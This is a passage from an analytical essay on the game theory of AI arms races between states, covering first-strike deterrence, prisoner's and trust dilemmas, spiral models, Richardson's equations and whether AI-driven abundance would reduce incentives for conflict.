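| Both hold back | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Both race | 0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

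An economy is more secure if it races, whatever its rival does and for any value of *ψ*, including zero, because the security formula rewards capability and gives no credit for caution. The value of *ψ* determines how much each economy's security suffers when the other races. When *ψ* is 2, both would be more secure if both held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When *ψ* is 0.5, both are more secure if both race, so any reason for joint restraint has to come from the danger of misaligned AI, which the formula leaves out.

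Catalini and colleagues assume the rivalry coefficient rather than estimate it. The coefficient has to account for every barrier between a rival's capability and an actual attack, such as time, distance and the rival's intentions. Subtraction also implies that each additional unit the rival has does as much harm as the last, however well protected a country already is.

People who argue over racing disagree about something close to the value of *ψ*. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the case for racing assumes that a country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains a decisive strategic advantage. The paper adds that a race needs a finish line, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. If AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, losing is much less frightening, because a country with less AI than its rival would be in much the same position as one with less income.

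### When more strength stops helping

Nuclear weapons provide the clearest case in which relative strength can lose its importance. A country has assured retaliation if enough of its weapons would survive any first strike to do unacceptable damage in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

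*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if any of it survives, and *I* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. If the chance of success is 90 per cent, a prize worth 122 is enough to tempt an attacker. At 50 per cent the prize must be worth 1,020, and at 10 per cent it must be worth 9,100.

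The size of the two arsenals matters in this formula only if it changes *π*, and after a certain point, adding weapons barely changes it. Imagine that one surviving submarine is enough to deter an attack, and that the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding and sinking each submarine. With ten submarines, the defender has an 89 per cent chance that at least one survives. With twenty, the chance is 99 per cent, and another twenty add about one percentage point.

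The defender becomes less secure if the attacker gets better at searching. If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine, the chance that at least one survives is only 40 per cent for a fleet of ten and 64 per cent for a fleet of twenty. These figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently. The true chances could be lower, because a new sensor that could find one submarine might well find them all.

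*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a race to AGI has no equivalent of retaliation. The first state to build an AGI that obeys it dominates the loser in every field. Under this assumption, waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and the severity of the catastrophe does not affect the point at which a state chooses to deploy its AI. These conclusions depend heavily on ruling out retaliation, yet a country that lost the race would still have its nuclear-armed submarines on the day it lost. Rendall and colleagues report fears that superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile launchers, but also note that AI could make nuclear forces harder to destroy. They warn that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

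Assured retaliation does not deter every attack, either, because few governments would start a nuclear war over a cyberattack on a port. Against lesser attacks a country needs resilience, the ability to absorb damage and keep going, which absolute wealth can buy. A year's supply of grain feeds a population for a year however much grain the neighbour has. The same goes for spare transformers, backup copies of data and hospitals that can run without the grid.

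Suppose a country needs 50 units of electricity to keep its essential services running. It has 60, and its rival can destroy 30. An attack would leave it with 30, and its services would fail. If both countries grow tenfold, the first has 600 and its rival can destroy 300. An attack would now leave it with 300, six times what it needs, although the ratio between the countries has not changed.

This works only if essential needs grow more slowly than the economy, and a country that comes to run its hospitals, banks and water supply on AI may need far more than 50 units. It also fails if the rival's power to destroy grows too much faster than the country's supply. If the supply grows five hundredfold, to 30,000, while the rival's power to destroy grows a thousandfold, also to 30,000, an attack would leave the country with nothing.

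## How can countries that want only safety end up in an arms race?

Two countries that could both live safely with few weapons may still fail to, because each has to decide what to build before it knows what the other will do. Suppose each can either restrain itself, which game theorists call cooperating (C), or arm, which they call defecting (D). Each outcome is written with a country's own choice first, so DC means that it arms while the other restrains itself. How the two countries rank the four possible outcomes determines which game they are in. In this table, higher numbers are better.

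| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| CC: both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| DC: I alone arm | 4 | 3 |
| DD: both arm | 2 | 2 |
| CD: I alone restrain myself | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that arms gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival arms. Both countries therefore arm and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

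In the trust dilemma, a country does best to show restraint if the others do. Jervis took this game from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. No hunter wants to leave his post, but each may do so if he suspects that another will.

A state in a prisoner's dilemma arms partly to gain an advantage, whereas a state in a trust dilemma arms only out of fear. The trust dilemma is therefore the more natural description of two security seekers, but *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) points out that the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma if striking first brings a large enough advantage.

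Even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is more likely if the same countries face it every year. Suppose a country that cheats gets 4 this year and 2 in every later year, because its rival never trusts it again, while a country that keeps its word gets 3 every year. Restraint is the better choice if each year matters more than half as much as the one before. Jervis therefore analysed the repeated prisoner's dilemma in much the same way as the trust dilemma. But the threat of losing future cooperation would do little to deter cheating in a race whose winner could end the contest for good.

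### A railway to Seistan

Officials do sometimes rank outcomes like this. In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memorandum on whether to extend the railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Jervis quotes his three possibilities:

- If Britain built a railway and Russia did not (DC), Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost.
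- If Russia built one and Britain did not (CD), Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage and Britain would be much worse off.
- If both built (DD), the advantages would cancel out. Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off, but it would be no worse off either.

Nicholson concluded that Britain should build a railway. He did not mention the fourth possibility, that neither country would build one, and Jervis thought the omission strongly biased the analysis. By Nicholson's own reckoning, Britain would have been as safe if neither country built as if both did, and it would have saved the cost of the railway.

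Once the fourth outcome is included, the right choice is less obvious. If the defensive advantage was worth more to Britain than the railway would cost, Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma and should have built whatever Russia did. If it was worth less, Britain was in a trust dilemma, and the choice depended on how likely Russia was to refrain from building. Nicholson also called the advantage defensive if Britain built the railway and offensive if Russia did, though a Russian officer might well have reversed the labels.

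### How much trust does restraint require?

In a trust dilemma, a country should restrain itself only if its rival is likely enough to do the same. Call that probability *p*. On average, restraint brings *p* × CC + (1 − *p*) × CD, and arming brings *p* × DC + (1 − *p*) × DD. Restraint is better when

*p* × (CC − DC) > (1 − *p*) × (DD − CD)

The left side is the expected loss from arming against a rival that would have held back. The right side is the expected loss from trusting a rival that arms. They are equal when *p* reaches the threshold

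*p*\* = (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)]

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 per cent. If being the only one to hold back were a catastrophe, worth −7 instead of 1, the threshold would be 9 / (1 + 9), or 90 per cent. A government that is 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back would restrain itself in the first case and arm in the second, although it values mutual restraint equally in both. To bring the threshold back to 50 per cent, the value of mutual restraint would have to rise from 4 to 12. In a prisoner's dilemma, CC − DC is negative, so a government would arm even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

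The threshold depends only on the gaps between the payoffs. If both countries became richer whatever they did, and every payoff rose by 100, the threshold would stay the same.

Jervis believed that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is fear of CD, the outcome in which one side cooperates and the other defects. American officials and scientists disagreed about how bad that outcome would be when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, so it could wait and see what the Soviet Union did. Supporters thought waiting was too dangerous because catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got the bomb first.

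Britain and Austria differed in the same way after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' affairs.

Safety of this kind helps most when it is passive. A country that fears nothing because it is stronger than everyone else has little to lose if cooperation breaks down, and its neighbours have reason to worry. Jervis thought the best situation was one in which a country could survive being cheated but would still lose a lot in a long conflict.

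Peace requires trust on both sides. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, express the same threshold as the highest level of mistrust at which peace is possible, and show that both countries' mistrust must stay below it. Suppose B is certain that A wants only safety, but A thinks B is probably greedy. A arms, and B arms too because it knows that A mistrusts it. Even if both countries fully trust each other's motives, they may still arm if each expects the other to.

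### How a small doubt can grow

The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fears that are harmless by themselves can reinforce each other until they cause a war. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

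Schelling's first model, which also appears in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), did not produce a spiral. He gave peace a value of 1, attacking alone 0.5, simultaneous attack 0 and being the only victim −0.5. With these values, a side does better to attack if the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. He then assumed that each side had a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, each can expect 0.64 from holding back and 0.4 from attacking, so both hold back. If it is 80 per cent on one side, the other side attacks first to protect itself, and the first side, expecting this, also attacks deliberately. In this model, fear leads either to no deliberate attack or to certain war, and never makes rational players gradually more likely to attack.

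Schelling got a gradual spiral only in his second model, where governments adjust their warning systems instead of deciding whether to attack. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss a bomber, but more likely to mistake a seagull for one and set off a "retaliation" when nobody has attacked. If one side becomes more likely to attack by accident, the other makes its own system more sensitive, which makes it more likely to attack by accident too.

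According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), in April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a press report that American bombers had taken off because meteorites and birds had appeared on radar screens. He said that if Soviet bombers had also taken off, the two fleets might have sighted each other over the Arctic and each concluded that war had begun.

Each side's reaction is the number of percentage points its chance of attacking rises for every point the other's rises. The spiral settles down if the product of the two reactions is less than 1. If both reactions are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and an initial one-point rise on one side grows to only about 1.3 points. If both are 0.9, the same rise grows to more than five points. If both are 1.1, the spiral does not settle.

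Schelling concluded that a country may be safer if it visibly gives up its ability to surprise its rival, because the rival then has less reason to strike early. The richer side may even benefit from paying to improve the other's warning system. He compared this to business partners who keep two padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

Baliga and Sjöström found that fear can spread step by step among rational governments if they vary enough in how willing they are to arm. Each government knows how strong its own financial, political or moral reasons against arming are, but not how strong its rival's are. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a simple version with one number for greed, the gain from being the only one to arm, and another for fear, the loss from being the only one not to.

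Let greed be 4 and fear 100, and suppose a government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. Governments with costs below 4 arm whatever they expect. They are the greedy ones, and they make up 5 per cent of the total. A government that expects its rival to arm with probability *q* will arm if its own cost is below

(1 − *q*) × 4 + *q* × 100

With *q* at 5 per cent, this comes to 8.8, so governments with costs between 4 and 8.8 arm as well, because they fear the greedy 5 per cent, even though an advantage alone wouldn't be worth the cost to them. That brings the share of governments that arm to 11 per cent, which frightens those with slightly higher costs. The share rises to 18 per cent, then 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100, although 95 per cent of governments would have preferred that nobody armed.

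Fear can stop spreading if some governments find arming too costly whatever their rival does. If costs ranged up to 120, for example, about 3 per cent of governments would be greedy and 17 per cent in total would arm, leaving 83 per cent unarmed. Fear can also stop spreading if few governments have fairly low costs, because those are the ones that would arm for fear of the greedy and so frighten the peaceful.

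Fear does not spread this way in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), an earlier paper by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. In its model, states are either greedy or security seekers, with nothing in between, and security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Which model is more realistic depends on how much governments vary, and nobody can observe that directly. Baliga and Sjöström also found that fear spreads only if both countries' costs of arming are secret. If everyone knows that one country has a high cost of arming, that country need fear only the greedy 5 per cent, and a rival that isn't greedy has no reason to fear it. So the process might stop if even one government could prove that it was reluctant to arm.

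Jervis had attributed spirals partly to poor judgement. Kydd's article showed that build-ups can rationally increase fear even when nobody is biased. If he is right, teaching leaders about the security dilemma would not be enough to get them out of it.

Kydd concluded that conflicts between two security seekers who mistake each other's motives are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree, because countries deal with each other repeatedly and may not know what the other has seen. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is greedy. A greedy B would certainly arm and a security-seeking B would not, but A's intelligence service mistakes restraint for arming 5 per cent of the time. A report that B is arming raises A's suspicion from 10 per cent to 69 per cent. If the service makes this mistake only 1 per cent of the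 time, false alarms are rarer, but each is more convincing, because the same report raises A's suspicion to 92 per cent.

With a 1 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred rounds is 63 per cent. If both countries can see that an error has occurred, two security seekers eventually learn to trust each other. If they can't, each may mistake the other's self-defence for aggression and never discover the mistake. However, Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that governments care only about the present round. A more patient government might take a risk to test its rival's intentions.

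### What can a government do to earn trust?

Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing, provided that greedy governments are rare. This is surprising, because greedy governments also want their rivals to disarm and will say whatever achieves that. Hitler, for example, agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, and later abandoned the agreement.

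In their solution, the most peaceful governments and the greediest ones both send soft messages, while governments in between, which mainly want to do whatever their rival does, send harsh ones. A harsh message makes a peaceful rival arm, but the sender then knows what that rival will do. When both sides send soft messages, each can rule out that the other is one of the governments in between, through which fear had spread. Real diplomats are unlikely to share such an elaborate code, so this result is more useful as evidence that talk can matter than as a description of how it works.

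Actions are more convincing if a greedy state would not want to copy them. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states would. His example was the Soviet Union under its last leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

Suppose two states play twice. Security seekers have the trust dilemma payoffs from the table, and greedy states have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each state thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is a security seeker, which is too low for restraint in a single round. In the second round, each restrains itself only if both did so in the first.

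- If the two rounds have equal stakes, a security seeker gains from restraint in the first round as long as its confidence is above 25 per cent. If the rival turns out to be greedy, it loses once and then arms. A greedy state would pretend only if its confidence were above 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, only security seekers hold back, so restraint reveals what they are.
- If the first round has a tenth of the stakes, a greedy state will also hold back, in order to exploit its rival in the second. Restraint proves nothing.
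- If the first round has five times the stakes, even a security seeker won't take the risk.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) cite some scholars who reject the pessimism of offensive realists and argue that well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to be believed but not too much to risk.

In this example, a workable signal exists at any level of trust, as the optimists claim, but the range of stakes that works narrows as trust falls. With 40 per cent confidence, the first round can have anywhere from 0.8 to 4 times the stakes of the second. With 10 per cent confidence, the range is only 0.2 to 0.25, and a government that slightly misjudged its rival would miss it. Greater vulnerability also narrows the range, so the countries with most to fear have the least room to reassure each other. If CD is −7 instead of 1, the range at 40 per cent confidence shrinks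 to about 0.14 to 0.16.

### Richardson's equations

The games leave out time. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, had already described how an arms race might develop from year to year, using two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and d*x*/d*t* and d*y*/d*t* are the rates at which they change. The first country builds faster when its rival has more arms, and *k* measures how strongly it responds. The burden of its own arms slows it down, and *a* measures how much. Its grievance against the rival, *g*, makes it build even if the rival has no arms. The second equation describes the other country in the same way.

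Suppose that neither country has any grievance, so *g* and *h* are zero, and that *a* and *b* are both 1. Each country starts with 100 units of arms, and time is measured in years.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reactions (*k* = *l* = 0.8) | 37 | 14 |
| Strong reactions (*k* = *l* = 1.2) | 272 | 739 |

Arms shrink toward zero if the countries react weakly to each other, meaning *k* × *l* is smaller than *a* × *b*, but grow without limit if they react strongly, even though the countries have no quarrel. This condition closely resembles Schelling's for his warning systems.

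The effect of removing grievances depends on how strongly the countries react to each other's arms. If reactions are weak and each country has a grievance of 10, arms settle at 50 units each, and removing the grievances would bring them down to zero. If reactions are strong, removing the grievances does not stop the race. Disarming one side does not stop it either. If one country starts with nothing and the other with 100 units, both have about 136 after five years. Goodwill, which is a negative grievance in the model, helps only if it arrives early. With strong reactions and goodwill of 10 on each side, equal arsenals shrink if they start below 50 units each and grow if they start above that level.

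Richardson's model allows arms races to grow without limit, but real governments run out of money. A more serious weakness is that the model's states react automatically. As Fearon points out, they do not decide how much to arm or whether to attack. They cannot foresee that their own weapons will provoke the rival, and they cannot offer it a deal or strike before it catches up. Their grievances also stay fixed, whereas in Kydd's work a build-up changes what the rival believes. After the Second World War, researchers turned to the prisoner's dilemma, in which states choose whether to arm.

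A government with foresight could end the race alone by reacting less strongly. If its rival's reaction is 1.2, it would need to keep its own below about 0.83. With a reaction of 0.8, both arsenals would eventually shrink, though very slowly, and the more restrained country would have about four-fifths as many arms as its rival throughout. Whether any government would accept that depends on what it thinks the rival could do with the extra arms.

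## If AI makes everyone rich, what is left to fight over?

In Baliga and Sjöström's example, fear spreads to every government because 5 per cent of them would arm even if they had nothing to fear. If AI left those governments with little to gain, fewer of them might arm, and peaceful governments would have less to fear. Much of a greedy state's motive is material, meaning that it wants to take land, resources or wealth from another state. Rendall and colleagues allow that growth from AI might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict, citing Drexler's step-by-step reasoning.

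### From a fixed total to a thousandfold expansion

Drexler made the argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and again in a 2024 essay with the same title. It begins with two actors, which could be states, dividing a fixed quantity of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Drexler then allows for diminishing returns by measuring the resources' value on a logarithmic scale. Every doubling is worth the same on this scale, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A state that seizes most of the total can then gain less than its victim loses, but the two still want opposite things.

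If two states each start with 50 of 100 units and the total grows by half, both could have 75. But if one took 90 per cent of the new total, it would have 135 and the other would have 15, less than a third of what it had before the growth. Drexler thinks both would still have strong reasons to fight.

If the total now grows a thousandfold, to 100,000 units, and one state takes 90 per cent, the other still has 10,000, which is 200 times what it started with. Each state cares most about getting a substantial share at all, and much less about whether that share is half or 90 per cent. A state that tries to take nearly everything also provokes resistance and may lose what it could have had peacefully. Drexler concludes that, given this risk, a state does better to aim for a division that the others consider reasonably fair.

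He adds that people can satisfy some desires completely, and that any number of people can use the same information at once. Growth also doesn't have to change the existing ranking. In the talk he imagined billionaires who build starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. Fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in such a world.

Governments have never had to think about growth on this scale. At 3.5 per cent a year, Drexler's figure for the world economy, a 50 per cent expansion takes about 12 years and a thousandfold expansion about 200. His argument works only if governments see the larger expansion coming while they can still change their plans. In the talk he therefore proposed unofficial discussions to draft agreements that governments could adopt once events had discredited their old assumptions.

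### Does the temptation shrink?

Drexler makes his case with diagrams and does not calculate how much risk a state should accept, but the calculation is short. Moving from half of the total to 90 per cent multiplies a state's wealth by 1.8, a gain worth 0.59 on a natural logarithmic scale (ln 1.8). That gain is the same whether the total is 100 units or 100,000, so growth does not reduce the temptation itself.

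What growth changes is how much a state can lose. A state that is sure of half of a thousandfold expansion will be better off than today by ln 1,000, or 6.91. With 90 per cent, it would be better off by 7.50. Suppose it could fight for the larger share, and would fall back to today's wealth if it lost. If *r* is the chance of losing, fighting pays only when

(1 − *r*) × 7.50 > 6.91

which means that *r* must be below about 8 per cent. The table gives the same limit for other amounts of growth, and for a milder contest in which the loser still keeps 10 per cent of the new total.

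| The total grows to | Value of half | Value of 90 per cent | Acceptable risk if the loser falls back to today's wealth | Acceptable risk if the loser keeps 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% | 27% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% | 27% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.82 | 14.40 | 4% | 27% |

In the milder contest, the limit is 27 per cent whether the total grows a lot or not at all. Drexler's argument therefore gives a strong reason to avoid a war that would destroy the new wealth, but little reason to avoid a contest that leaves the wealth intact and decides only who gets most of it, such as a struggle over markets or orbital slots.

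Drexler concedes part of this in a footnote to the essay. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year to spend who considers two doublings, one from $100,000 to $200,000 and the other from $100 million to $200 million. The logarithmic scale gives both the same value, but most people would care far more about the first. He answers that the value of an outcome depends on the person's circumstances when choosing, and that governments today would be considering abundance from a position of relative poverty.

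This answer implies that the value of extra wealth falls faster than it does under logarithmic preferences. If having *x* times today's wealth is worth 1 − 1/*x*, for example, no amount of wealth is worth more than 1. A state with these preferences should race only if its chance of losing the whole thousandfold gain is less than one in 2,000. In the milder contest, however, the highest chance of losing it should accept is 10 per cent, with or without growth. Growth removes the temptation in that contest only if the state reaches a point where it has enough. If it didn't value wealth beyond 100 times today's level, for instance, even the loser's 10 per cent share would satisfy it.

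The footnote also says that governments must face effectively a single decision about a very large expansion. If the same growth came as ten doublings and a government judged each in turn, an equal share of the next doubling would be worth 0.69 and 90 per cent would be worth 1.28. The government would then accept up to a 46 per cent chance of losing that doubling's gain. Growth seems more likely to come this way, since nobody can know at the start how much there will be to share.

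A state must also expect a decent share. With only 1 per cent of the thousandfold total, it would still be 20 times richer than today, but it should accept up to a 60 per cent chance of losing that gain for a chance at 90 per cent of the total. Drexler recognises that a reasonable division matters, and his argument gives the stronger state a reason to offer one. But a promise of great wealth for the world as a whole will not reassure a government that expects its rival to keep nearly all of it.

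### Have rich countries stopped taking land?

Countries have already become many times richer than they were two centuries ago, and conquest has become rarer. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) connects the two trends through the source of a state's income. States that depend on land rents, the income from owning land and what lies under it, have more to gain from taking territory than states that produce goods and services. This would also explain why some states still have strong economic reasons for conquest although its profits have fallen overall.

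If this is right, the source of a country's wealth matters more than the amount, and AI could make land either a less important source or a more important one. An economy that earns its income from software and automated factories may have little use for a neighbour's farmland. But if AI makes labour and expertise cheap everywhere, a larger share of the world's income could go to whoever owns the energy, minerals and building sites that the machines need. Some production-oriented states might then come to depend on land again.

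Oil is a difficult case for any theory of this kind, because a conqueror can extract it without the willing help of a skilled population. Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, ask why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth is so easy to take. They argue that a more productive country needs fewer people and less equipment to win, but gives up more by using them for war. For example, an occupation that takes 200,000 soldiers would cost a country $20 billion a year in lost output if each soldier could have produced $100,000 a year at home, but only $1 billion if each could have produced $5,000.

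Coe and Markowitz used similar historical episodes to put upper and lower bounds on the costs and benefits of seizing the Persian Gulf's oil reserves. They found that the United States would not have profited from conquering them in 2003. Iraq, with its much less productive economy, stood to gain considerably more in 1990. Robot armies might change the calculation, because a country that could build them cheaply would take few workers out of its economy by going to war, although it would still have to divert factories and computing power.

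Other scholars doubt that countries fight for oil at all. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding argues that a conqueror would have to capture the oilfields without destroying them, hold them against a hostile population, withstand other countries' reactions and find companies willing to invest. She treats Japan's seizure of the Dutch East Indies during the Second World War and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as desperate gambles by governments that feared for their survival. Japan faced an American oil embargo, and Saddam Hussein believed the United States wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Markowitz's estimate suggests that Iraq also had a material motive, which is compatible with Meierding's explanation.

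Oil can contribute to war even if nobody fights to own it. Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, linked between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to oil in some way. For example, oil income can protect an aggressive leader from opposition at home. Wealth from AI might do the same for a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes.

Rich countries also tend to be democratic, open to trade and friendly with one another, so it is hard to isolate the effect of wealth on war. Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, tried to separate these influences by comparing pairs of countries after the Second World War. He found that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests were each associated with fewer military disputes or wars. In his analysis, they also explained the peace among democracies that other scholars had attributed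 to democracy. Allan Dafoe objected in 2011 that errors in the analysis had hidden democracy's effect. The disagreement matters for the United States and China because growth can make both countries richer without making both democratic.

We also shouldn't expect capitalism to end war, which is much older. The economic historian Mark Harrison observes in *Capitalism at War* that every society with an organised government, including slave and serf societies, has engaged in warfare.

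Rich countries may also fight over different things. In *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019) expect states that depend less on land to care less about controlling territory and more about secure access to distant markets. Such states should fight over territory less often, but invest more in forces that can operate far from home and use them at greater distances. A country that has lost interest in its neighbour's land can therefore become a greater threat to countries across an ocean, as the United States became to Japan after taking the Philippines. In an AI race, those distant interests would presumably include chip factories and the shipping routes that serve them.

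### What stays scarce

Economists call a good scarce if people have to choose between uses for it. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects this kind of scarcity to remain however productive AI becomes. Nobody can manufacture more space on the Earth's surface, so its price is likely to rise as other things become plentiful. People will also keep wanting originals even if perfect copies exist, partly because owning the original confers status.

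The economist Fred Hirsch called things like these positional goods in a book published in 1976. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good*, reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. They include several kinds of good:

- Old master paintings and natural landscapes, which nobody can produce more of.
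- Status symbols, which lose their appeal when everyone has one.
- Quiet suburbs and undiscovered tourist destinations, which people spoil by crowding into them.

Hirsch put leadership with the suburbs, because he thought people enjoyed sharing it less than holding it alone.

People often waste effort competing for things that only a few can have. When more people want the same few leadership jobs, for instance, they all spend longer in education, but the number of jobs stays the same. Two governments competing to be the world's leading power could likewise keep competing, each spending more as it grew richer.

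In *The Mirage of Abundance*, published online in 2026, Tyssedal applies Hirsch's ideas to AI. He argues that some goods will remain scarce even if AI creates abundance, so people will still have conflicting interests and incentives to misuse powerful AI. He therefore rejects the common suggestion that abundance will secure social harmony. Tyssedal is writing mainly about conflicts within societies, and his examples of scarce goods include pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. But territory fits the definition at least as well, because economic growth can't create more of a particular place, such as Taiwan.

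Growth in everyone's income can leave people with no more of a scarce good than before. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which machines can reproduce one good cheaply while the supply of another is fixed. Suppose every household spends 30 per cent of its income on land. If all incomes rise a thousandfold and the amount of land is fixed, the price of land also rises a thousandfold, and each household can buy only as much land as before. The paper concludes that high consumption can coexist with concentrated access to whatever is still scarce.

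Land may not be worth fighting over even though it stays scarce. Suppose a state gives land a weight of 30 per cent and everything else 70 per cent. Raising its share of the land from half to 90 per cent is then worth 0.3 × 0.59, or 0.18. If losing a war would wipe out the whole thousandfold gain in other goods, worth 0.7 × 6.91, or 4.84, the state should accept a risk of at most 3.5 per cent. Here Drexler's argument holds up well against Tyssedal's, because states with conflicting interests can still agree that they would lose too much in a war. But if the state could lose only land, the limit would again be 27 per cent. Abundance might therefore do more to prevent a large war over Taiwan than to stop either side from taking a small island that it expected the other not to defend.

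It is harder to give everyone more status than more wealth. Catalini and colleagues predict a "status games economy", in which people whose needs AI has met spend more of their effort competing for status. People already pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because nobody can mass-produce them. Drexler thinks vast absolute wealth could soften this competition somewhat, since even those at the bottom would live well. That may be enough for people who want comfort, but it does little for a government that wants to be ahead of its rivals.

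Drexler is less confident about power over others, which he calls "problematic" and connects to the security of unequal states. In the talk he said that people object to others' wealth and security because those who have them tend to use them at everyone else's expense. A state that wants to dictate its neighbours' policies gains no power over them from growth that makes them equally able to refuse. Drexler's answer depends on defences good enough to protect the weaker side.

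A government that wants to spread an ideology, explore space or build the most capable AI can always use more resources. A Mises Institute commentary gives the example of leading AI laboratories, which must divide their computing power between training larger models, safety research, scientific experiments and serving customers. Efficiency gains have made them more ambitious, and they are still short of computing power. A state that valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last would accept up to a 44 per cent chance of losing the whole thousandfold gain in order to raise its share from half to 90 per cent.

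## Why does the fear remain when there is little to gain?

A government with no wish to dominate its rival may still fear losing to it. Growth can make winning a contest less valuable without making defeat any less harmful, and a country deciding whether to hold back has to consider both.

Drexler assigned numbers to them in *Coercive Cooperation*, another of his essays on AI. Two great powers each choose either to cooperate, by seeking defences that leave both secure, or to seek domination. The table gives the payoffs for one power.

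| | The rival cooperates | The rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **The country cooperates** | 95 | −100 |
| **The country seeks domination** | 100 | Uncertain, from −100 to 100 |

In Drexler's payoffs, a country that dominates a cooperative rival gets 100, only 5 more than if it had cooperated, because both would be rich anyway. Drexler writes that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate, but his payoffs, taken literally, make a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does, because it gains the extra 5 if the rival cooperates and faces an uncertain contest instead of certain defeat if the rival doesn't.

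That conclusion rests on a difference of 5, which could easily be wrong. Drexler notes that this figure reflects only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". It may also overstate the winner's gain. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure countries that fear its AI. They suggest that it might lose a lot by ruling as a tyrant instead of outgrowing its rivals.

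If domination is worth less than 95, a country has reason to cooperate when it trusts its rival enough. The threshold formula for the trust dilemma shows how much trust is enough. Drexler did not make this calculation. It also requires a value for mutual competition, for which the table uses 0, the middle of his range.

| Value of dominating the rival | Confidence needed if defeat is worth −100 | Confidence needed if defeat is worth −10 |
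|---|---|---|
| 100 | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 90 | 95% | 67% |
| 0 | 51% | 10% |

Abundance helps a lot if it makes domination worthless, because the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint before holding back itself falls from 95 to 51 per cent. Removing the gains from domination can't lower that threshold any further. A country with nothing to gain should still arm if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so, because it remains vulnerable to defeat. Making defeat less terrible can remove the need for confidence altogether. If defeat were no worse than mutual competition, a country that preferred cooperation to domination could hold back whatever it expected its rival to do.

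The figures would be lower if competition itself were dangerous, for example because both countries might lose control of their AI. If mutual competition is valued at −50 instead of 0, the 95 per cent falls to 91 and the 51 per cent falls to 34.

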